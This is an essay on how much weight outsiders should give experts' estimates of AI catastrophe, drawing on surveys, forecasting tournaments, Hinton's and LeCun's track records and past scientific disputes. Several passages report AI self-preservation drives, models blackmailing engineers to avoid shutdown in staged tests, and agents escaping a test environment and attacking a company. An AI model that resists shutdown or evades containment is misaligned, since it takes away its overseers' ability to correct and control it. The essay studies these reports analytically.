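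Respondents said how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. For example, an AI that books flights has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it couldn't book any afterward. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Field wrongly says in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it. A third of respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew only the name.

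Field finds two outlooks among the respondents. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves, and they want AI researchers to worry about catastrophe. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

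| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
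| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The 77 percent in the top row (78 in the abstract) is a weaker endorsement than it seems. Since 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can think her colleagues should consider catastrophic risks and still find the current warnings exaggerated.

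"Two outlooks" also overstates how divided experts are. Field links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The average academic's answer is near the middle of the scale on most of these statements.

The second row doesn't fit well with the idea that academics are unworried because they don't know about instrumental convergence. Most of them didn't know the term, but they were nearly as likely as the safety researchers to expect drives for self-preservation, which is roughly what the term means. The two groups differed much more on whether people could switch such a system off. Testing people on vocabulary can also make them look more ignorant than they are. Forty-one percent were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses, and nobody would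 conclude from this that they aren't machine learning experts.

The averages in the safety researchers' column come from very few people. Field reports that safety researchers were 9 percent of the sample, which is ten people at most. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven researchers, and most came from one fellowship.

### Whether knowledge causes concern

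The respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, though the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

The gap looks larger for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term at least fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But that 15 percent is only about four people out of 26. If the 26 included the seven safety researchers, as seems likely, they account for part of the gap, because their average of 1.29 is only possible if none of them agreed. Without them, the figure is four out of 19, or 21 percent, and the difference between that and 41 percent could just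 about be chance.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, an outsider should give more weight to researchers who have studied the subject. But the link could also run the other way, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely than others to believe in astrology, probably because believers are more likely to learn the term, not because they have examined the evidence more carefully.

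An experiment can separate these two explanations, and Field included a small one. Respondents rated the statements, spent a few minutes reading one of four texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The first text was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about machines with the wrong goals. The second was Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario of the near future. The fourth, a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction, served as the comparison.

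Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust, but it is very weak evidence because only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text. With answers this varied, a simple comparison of two groups of that size would usually miss a real difference of half a point. Five minutes of reading is also too little to teach anyone a field.

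Kestin and Soares's result seems to contradict Field's. Before the talk, people in their Harvard audience who had read a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as those who had read little. But the comparison leaves out the people who matter most, because newcomers who thought the idea ridiculous would have stayed at home.

A better experiment would recruit a few hundred doctoral students in machine learning who are willing to take either of two courses, and randomly assign them to one on AI safety, including its best critics, or one on something unrelated. If the safety students were more worried than the others a year later, studying the subject would have increased their worry. Researchers could also ask students about the risk in their first year, before they specialise, and again later. If those who go on to study AI safety were already more worried than their peers, and their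 estimates barely change, their concern came before their study of the subject. A rise in concern would not show whether the course had taught the students something true or merely persuaded them.

### People who chose to work on the danger

Self-selection can make AI safety researchers more worried than other machine learning researchers even if they know nothing that the others don't. Imagine 1,000 students of machine learning, of whom 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and 900 put it at 2 percent. Suppose a fifth of the first group go into AI safety, but only one in a hundred of the second. The safety field then has 20 members from the first group and 9 from the second, so its median estimate is 25 percent, while the median among the remaining students is 2 percent.

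The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Its organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median answer was 25 percent and the average was 34 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, which was the median among machine learning authors in 2023.

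The organisers say the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserved full-time work. One critic complained that most of those invited shared an outlook, and that the reading list included memos by the most prominent people who held it. An organiser accepted that the group was selected in this way, but doubted that the memos had much influence, because many attendees had long thought about these questions and probably answered before reading the memos.

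The question was also open to interpretation. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if people as they are today no longer existed but human preferences still shaped the future. When the survey asked where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. They leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into the danger of AI systems seizing power themselves. It is therefore a mistake to quote the 25 percent as the chance that a rogue AI will kill everyone.

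Machine learning researchers are also self-selected. A student who expects AI to end the world is less likely to spend her career making it more capable, and Kestin and Soares list career choice among the reasons AI researchers' estimates of the risk might be too low. The effect could be large, but nobody has measured it.

Cancer specialists also choose their field because they think cancer is important, but we trust them about tumours because they get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Safety researchers get that feedback when they test a model, but not when they estimate the probability of extinction, so their high median estimate may be little more than the opinion they held when they entered the field.

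### Why specialists and superforecasters disagree

Superforecasters didn't choose AI as a career, so they avoid this form of self-selection. But they earned their name on questions with much shorter time horizons. In one large project, the average question was open for 214 days.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Besides extinction, participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate of that chance was 12 percent among the AI experts and 2.13 percent among the superforecasters.

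The specialists were more pessimistic about other dangers as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, domain experts put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But a reader's comment below the announcement gives medians of 0.55 percent and 0.074 percent for extinction through nuclear war, a factor of about seven, which is almost as large as the factor of eight for AI. If specialists are that much more pessimistic about a technology from the 1940s, their knowledge of AI can't be the whole reason for their pessimism about AI.

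The experts weren't a typical sample of their professions either. About 42 percent of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. One participant commented on Astral Codex Ten that they had joined as a biology expert and had gone along with everyone else's predictions on AI.

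Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that four months of discussion barely moved either side because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer expect to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. That fits their explanation, but people who sincerely expect the trouble to come late would make the same forecasts. They also observe that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is more telling because people who mostly talk to those who agree with them might make that mistake.

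Critics of the tournament thought the superforecasters didn't know the arguments, while one participant thought most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning. The institute tested the critics' explanation in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

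The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting a million years) by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six who lowered their estimates credited governments' response to AI that spring, not anything the sceptics had said.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that people doubt the danger only because they haven't studied it. These sceptics had studied it for two working weeks and could explain the case for worrying, yet their estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. The evidence is not conclusive, because the institute had picked them for giving estimates below 1 percent at the end of a tournament on the subject, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade had probably been excluded. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the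 project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned participants.

The two groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and added other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population, the median probabilities were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Several sceptics thought even a 1 percent risk was high.

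The 22 participants couldn't find an event before 2030 that would settle their argument. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group, that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their own forecasts, learning whether this had happened would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. It would be worth asking them again now that agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked a company.

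Their deeper disagreement was about which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. People don't learn which starting point is right by training neural networks or predicting next year's elections.

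### Which fields the claim needs

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. According to *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, medical researchers concluded from studies that the treatment didn't work, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

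Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy making a similar complaint about AI researchers who dismiss the danger. Yampolskiy says that they are experts in their own branch of AI and not automatically in its safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. (He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent.)

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides when someone is trespassing on another field's expertise. Safety researchers could say that LeCun trespasses when he dismisses the risk of extinction. LeCun could reply that they are squatters, claiming authority over a question that nobody has shown any skill at answering.

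On Ballantyne's account, trespassers lack evidence that the people in the field have, or the skill to interpret it. The doctors had trials of vitamin C, and Pauling would not accept them. Safety researchers have tests of how current models behave, so a professor who hasn't looked at those tests is trespassing if they announce that we can always turn an AI off. No field has comparable evidence about extinction itself, so nobody who gives an opinion on that question is trespassing.

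The adversarial collaboration gives a good idea of which fields the full claim needs, because Rosenberg and colleagues list four issues that drove the disagreement:

- How long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people. Machine learning researchers know about the methods and economists about the investment behind them.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction. This calls for experiments on models, but philosophers are better trained to say whether an argument like instrumental convergence makes the outcome likely or only possible.
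- Whether it would be hard for an advanced AI to kill everyone. Biologists know about pathogens, and security specialists know how well defenders could protect laboratories, power grids and weapons.
- How well society would respond. This is a matter for economists, political scientists and people who have run a government agency in an emergency.

Forecasters can help combine the answers because they have practice at not overestimating a probability when a story is vivid, but they still need to learn about viruses from someone who knows the subject.

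Knowing one of these subjects perfectly would still leave most of the uncertainty. Suppose a machine learning researcher knew that AI had a 50 percent chance of gaining both the ability and the inclination to kill everyone. If its chance of then succeeding were somewhere between 0.1 and 20 percent, the total risk would be somewhere between 0.05 and 10 percent. A biologist or a security engineer could do more to narrow that range than another thousand machine learning researchers.

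These specialists don't all agree. One Astral Codex Ten commenter with a degree in ecology and evolutionary biology argued that large populations usually take a long time to go extinct, and that natural pathogens tend to finish off species that are already rare. The biology expert who had gone along with the majority on AI was more worried than the superforecasters about engineered diseases, but couldn't convince them, partly because the tournament prohibited sharing dangerous information. A specialist may have good reasons but be unable to share them, which leaves outsiders with only the specialist's word.

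Experts can have relevant knowledge about fields close to their own. Watson uses the term "epistemic neighborliness" to help distinguish experts whose knowledge carries over from trespassers. A security researcher who has spent years containing malicious software has something to contribute on containing AI agents, even if she has never trained a model.

Most surveys ask every respondent to estimate the overall risk. A more useful survey would ask virologists about the virus, security engineers about the break-in and machine learning researchers about what the model could do, and would tell each group what to assume about the other steps. An outsider could then see which step the disagreement comes from and whether the experts on that step are the ones who are worried.

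## How well AI experts have predicted

Goldman recommends that people who can't judge an expert's reasons check the expert's past forecasts. Constantin quotes Huang telling Ezra Klein about Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong," and Scribner reports that Huang also called the track record of AI doomers "literally horrible". One correct prediction by Hinton is enough to refute the first claim. It is harder to say whether his record, or that of AI experts in general, gives an outsider any reason to believe or doubt what they say about catastrophe.

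### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his best-known failed forecast at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because he thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which many retellings leave out, though an article in The New Republic includes it. The doctor who wrote the article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of these predictions.

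The ten years are nearly over, and American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of radiologists has grown by about 10 percent since the forecast and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Their caseload rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

Hinton did better on the technical half of his forecast. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes many models that beat radiologists on standardised tests. One, released in 2017, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most models look for a single condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a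 great deal of radiologists", a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes and disputes.

Even if software could read scans perfectly, radiologists would still have had plenty to do. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, though one of her readers objected that many now work remotely and do little besides interpret images. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. And when scans became faster, doctors ordered more of them.

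Hinton accepts most of this. In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he calls his forecast "a bad prediction" and says he was "way early". He had based his idea of a radiologist's job on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but doesn't give a new date.

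The economist Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on many things outside it. Warnings about AI catastrophe likewise combine predictions about what AI will be able to do with claims that also depend on things outside AI expertise.

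The obstacles may be different, though. A hospital that wants to replace a radiologist with AI needs a regulator's approval and an insurer's cover, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission. Hinton's mistake is a good reason to distrust his predictions about how quickly organisations will adopt AI, but a weaker reason to distrust his predictions about what an agent might do by itself.

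### Hinton on neural networks and rogue agents

Hinton's early confidence in neural networks is the clearest counterexample to Huang's "all". Wright (2026) recalls in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* that most researchers at the time were trying to make machines reason by manipulating symbols. Hinton thought machines modelled loosely on the brain would do better. In 1986 he proposed a method for predicting the next word in a sequence, which CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes as the basis of today's language models.

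Wright doubts that even Hinton understood in 1983 how powerful neural networks would become. Nearly thirty years passed before they clearly beat rival methods at recognising images. If Wright had asked Hinton when that would happen, Hinton might have made another famously wrong prediction.

Hinton also warned about rogue AI before there was much evidence of it. In October 2023 he predicted that AI could learn to manipulate people to avoid being switched off (Hogg, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, 2023). He imagined systems that write code to change how they learn (Fortune, 2024). By July 2025 he could point to models that had tried to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025), though in staged tests. A year later OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated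 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Hinton deserves some credit for taking such behaviour seriously when many people called it science fiction. But his warnings match it only loosely, because METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which is different from resisting a shutdown. He also gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can say how accurate the warnings were.

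Some of his other forecasts are too vague to score. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would get even better in 2026 and become able to replace many more jobs (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). Few people would have disagreed with the first part. The second part doesn't specify how many jobs, or whether employers would actually replace anyone.

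### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun has mostly predicted what language models won't do. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves with it. He thought no model trained only on text, however powerful, would ever learn this, because nobody writes such things down. ChatGPT came out that November, and within months language models were answering questions like this correctly. LeCun's defenders can say the models could have picked up the answer from online discussion of his example, but models can also answer new variations on it.

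In 2023 LeCun argued mathematically that language models were doomed. These models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 percent, that probability is 37 percent after 100 tokens and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. Yet models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve a hard mathematics problem, and this usually improves their answers. In the formula, every mistake is independent and permanent, but a model can often notice an error and correct it.

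Some of LeCun's other statements have not been proven wrong, but they are hard to test. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him in 2024 complaining that AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear a dinner table in one attempt, as a ten-year-old can. He was describing the AI of the time and didn't say how long those limits would last. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports that he also doubts language models can reach human-level intelligence, but people disagree about what would count as reaching it.

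LeCun expects world models to replace language models. He said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system.

Wright disputes LeCun's claim that AI researchers understand their models well enough to rule out large, harmful surprises. He lists several abilities that nobody had planned, including writing computer code and working out what another person is thinking. On classic tests of that last ability, GPT-3 answered 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 95 percent. GPT-4 may have seen some of these questions in training, and an unexpected ability isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, these surprises weaken any reassurance based on researchers' understanding of their models.

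### Why two famous records prove so little

Very few of either man's forecasts have been specific enough to check:

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | True on many benchmarks, but not of the whole job |
| Hinton: an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl | 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
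| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that objects move with a table | 2022 | None | Wrong within about a year |
| LeCun: nobody sensible will build AI systems around language models | 2025 | January 2030 | Open |

This is far too little to show which man is the better forecaster.

The forecasts aren't a random sample either. People remember striking forecasts, and a forecaster's opponents keep repeating the ones that fail. Huang, for example, brings up radiology to argue that AI won't destroy jobs. If an expert made 50 forecasts and 35 came true, an opponent could make the expert's record look bad by listing only the 15 failures.

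Huang's claim is false as he put it. He could fairly say that Hinton's most famous forecast with a date attached was badly wrong about AI's effect on a profession. Judging experts' records properly requires choosing the questions in advance and counting every answer.

### How groups of experts have done

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average the experts did little better than someone who gives each answer one chance in three, and worse than simple formulas that extend recent trends. Specialists hardly beat experts from other fields. About 15 percent of the outcomes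 that experts called impossible happened.

Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with journalists tended to be less accurate. That is a reason to be wary of trusting Hinton or LeCun because he is famous, and the 15 percent figure is a reason to doubt Huang's estimate of zero. But Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections, wars and economies. Expertise might be more useful in AI, where knowing how one system works could help predict what the next will do.

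The AI Impacts surveys provide a partial test of this. In 2016 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and enough time has passed to check some of their median dates:

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
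| Write a high school essay that would get a good grade | 2026 | ChatGPT could do it by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | About 2050 | AI systems reached that level in 2025 |

The researchers did well on poker, but missed the Putnam mathematics milestone by about 25 years and were too optimistic about laundry. A median date is one by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, so even perfect forecasters would see some milestones arrive early and others late. Four of the 32 milestones are also too few to establish the overall record. But an error as large as the one on the Putnam is a reason to be wary of the same community's dates for more distant events. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

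Tetlock later helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

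Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, an online summary of research in the field, the specialists had assigned an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. For example, EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* reports that the specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. It happened in July 2025.

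The size of the specialists' lead depends on how one measures it. They gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The specialists' median forecast would score 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, both of which are very poor. There were also only a few AI questions, and they weren't independent. One unexpectedly good generation of models can beat several benchmarks, so anyone who expected fast progress gets credit several times for one correct guess.

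Experts may still be making the same mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters, who were the more conservative group in 2022, now expect some advances sooner than the experts do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects that by 2028 a model will succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert expects this by 2030.

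AI has often improved faster on tests than experts expected, but it has changed radiology much more slowly than Hinton expected. These findings are compatible, because a forecaster could easily make both mistakes at once.

### From forecasting progress to forecasting catastrophe

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports no clear relationship between how accurately participants in a forecasting tournament answered short-run questions and how high they estimated existential risk to be. If the people who forecast AI progress most accurately had also given higher estimates of long-run risk, worried experts could have claimed to have the better record.

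With so few questions about AI, the institute could have missed a weak relationship. Even a strong one would have been hard to interpret, because in years when AI improves quickly, people who always expect fast progress look skilful even if they aren't.

A catastrophe also requires more than AI progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will be capable of killing everyone by 2100, and a 1 percent chance that it will do so if it can. Her total is 0.4 percent. If she learns that she has been underestimating progress and raises the 40 to 80, her total rises only to 0.8 percent. To reach 10 percent, she would have to raise the 1 percent, and benchmarks don't measure how likely a capable AI is to kill everyone.

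Faster progress could still raise the 1 percent, because it leaves people less time to find faults and pass laws. Some short-run events are also more relevant to the danger than test scores are. Forecasters could predict how often agents will escape from test environments next year, how long companies will take to notice, and how many safeguards outside testers will get around. Someone who did well on fifty such questions would still have no record on extinction, but their views on loss of control would deserve more weight than those of someone who had predicted fifty benchmark results.

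### Why the absence of a catastrophe doesn't refute a 10 percent risk

Anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent thinks it probably won't happen, so the lack of one doesn't prove them wrong. Some people who call Hinton's predictions wrong may mean only that he keeps warning of a catastrophe and it hasn't come.

In July 2025, according to Digital Watch, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 percent. Suppose an outsider thinks this figure and zero are equally likely to be right. A catastrophe by July 2045 would rule out zero. If none happens, her confidence in Hinton's figure should fall only from 50 percent to 0.8/1.8, or about 44 percent, because his figure implied an 80 percent chance of no catastrophe and zero implied 100 percent.

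Hinton's critics can fairly complain that his deadline moves, because a forecast can never be checked if its deadline is pushed back every year. By the middle of 2026 he was giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years, or by 2056, according to PureSource News. About a year earlier, his deadline had been 2045 and the event had been catastrophic harm.

With a fixed deadline, years without a catastrophe should gradually lower the estimate. If a 20 percent risk is spread evenly over 20 years, then after ten years without a catastrophe, the risk for the remaining ten is about 10.6 percent. If Hinton still gave 20 percent for those ten years, he would have to explain what he had learned that made the danger look worse.

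## How earlier scientific disputes and technical fears were settled

Nobody will be able to check Hinton's extinction forecast for decades. But scientists have settled many disputes in which one person contradicted a whole field, and a few in which people feared that an experiment would destroy the world.

### Two dissenters who were right

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy, proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and had drifted apart. He pointed to the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America and to similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for the next half-century.

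Wegener's critics had better reasons to reject continental drift than his being an outsider. He thought that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also estimated that America and Europe were separating by about 250 centimetres a year, roughly a hundred times the actual rate.

Surveys of the ocean floor changed geologists' minds. In the 1950s researchers found a rift running along the mid-Atlantic ridge, and in the 1960s they found matching magnetic stripes in the rock on either side of such ridges. Molten rock comes up at the ridge, records the direction of Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and moves outward. Each time the field reverses, a new stripe begins on both sides. By 1967 most geologists accepted that continents move, 55 years after Wegener proposed the idea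 and 37 years after he died.

Robin Warren and Barry Marshall waited a much shorter time. *Managing dangerous liaisons* describes Warren as a clinical pathologist and Marshall as a resident, a doctor still in training. Warren had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples dating back to 1979, especially in inflamed stomachs. According to the review *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, many people believed at the time that germs couldn't survive in stomach acid. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* reports that the two Australians met great scepticism when they proposed in 1984 that bacteria caused the inflammation.

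Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to try to satisfy Koch's postulates, a traditional set of tests for whether a microbe causes a disease (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013, *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*). The drink inflamed his stomach, and researchers recovered the bacteria from it, but he didn't get an ulcer. Trials on patients were better evidence. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers came back within a year in 8 percent of patients who had taken antibiotics and 86 percent of those who had taken a placebo. A panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

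In 1954, the eminent American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the right kind. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before his report and found that researchers had already largely given up on bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong species, and others couldn't repeat their results. Meanwhile, surgeons had found an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work. Doctors were therefore following the evidence they had and not just Palmer, although in the popular version of this story he alone held the field back for 30 years.

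### Two dissenters who were wrong

Peter Duesberg had far better credentials than Marshall. He was a professor at Berkeley, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and an expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. He later blamed the disease mainly on recreational drugs and on AZT, a medicine doctors gave to HIV patients.

British researchers could test his claim on men with haemophilia, who had injected clotting products made from other people's blood. Some of these products carried HIV. Among men with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 of those without the virus died each year, while the rate among those with it had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Doctors then began to prescribe combinations of drugs that attack HIV, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997.

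In 2000, when few scientists still took Duesberg's theory seriously, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa put him on an advisory panel. Mbeki's government was slow to provide HIV drugs, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Linus Pauling, Ballantyne's example of an expert who strayed outside his field, had even more prestige than Duesberg. In 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients in hospital records. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how ill they were at the start. In trials published in 1979 and 1985, the Mayo Clinic randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo, and the vitamin made no difference. Pauling was slightly closer to the truth about colds. Regular doses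 seem to shorten adults' colds by about 8 percent, though they don't prevent colds in most people.

| Dissenter | Credentials at the time | What settled the dispute | How long it took | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Meteorologist, an outsider in geology | Surveys of the ocean floor | 55 years | Yes, but not about the cause |
| Marshall and Warren | A trainee doctor and a hospital pathologist | Trials of antibiotics | About 10 years | Yes |
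| Duesberg | Leading expert on retroviruses | Deaths among haemophiliacs, and HIV drugs | About 10 years | No |
| Pauling | Two Nobel Prizes, neither in medicine | Randomised trials | About 10 years for cancer | No |

Ranking these people by their credentials would have put the ones who were wrong at the top. Counting only relevant experts would have correctly excluded Pauling, but it would also have excluded Wegener, who was right, and included Duesberg, who was wrong. In all four cases, researchers settled the dispute by measuring something whose result depended on whether the dissenter was right.

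### Why famous dissenters are a poor guide

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from successes because the failures are no longer visible. *Complement proteins in unexpected places*, an editorial, defends a disputed idea about the immune system partly by recalling Marshall and other scientists whose colleagues wrongly rejected their ideas. It urges researchers in the new field to continue despite the "ephemeral fuss". The disputed idea may well be right, but Marshall's success is hardly evidence for it, because people with mistaken ideas can tell the same story about him.

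An example with invented figures shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 scientists each reject what their field believes, and 20 of them are right. If textbooks and newspapers mention 15 of those 20 and only 15 of the 980 who are wrong, half of the dissenters people have heard of would be right, compared with 2 percent of all dissenters. Nobody knows the real figures, but a historian could estimate them by listing everyone who publicly rejected a consensus in, say, 1980, before anyone knew how the disputes would end, and then finding out what happened to each claim.

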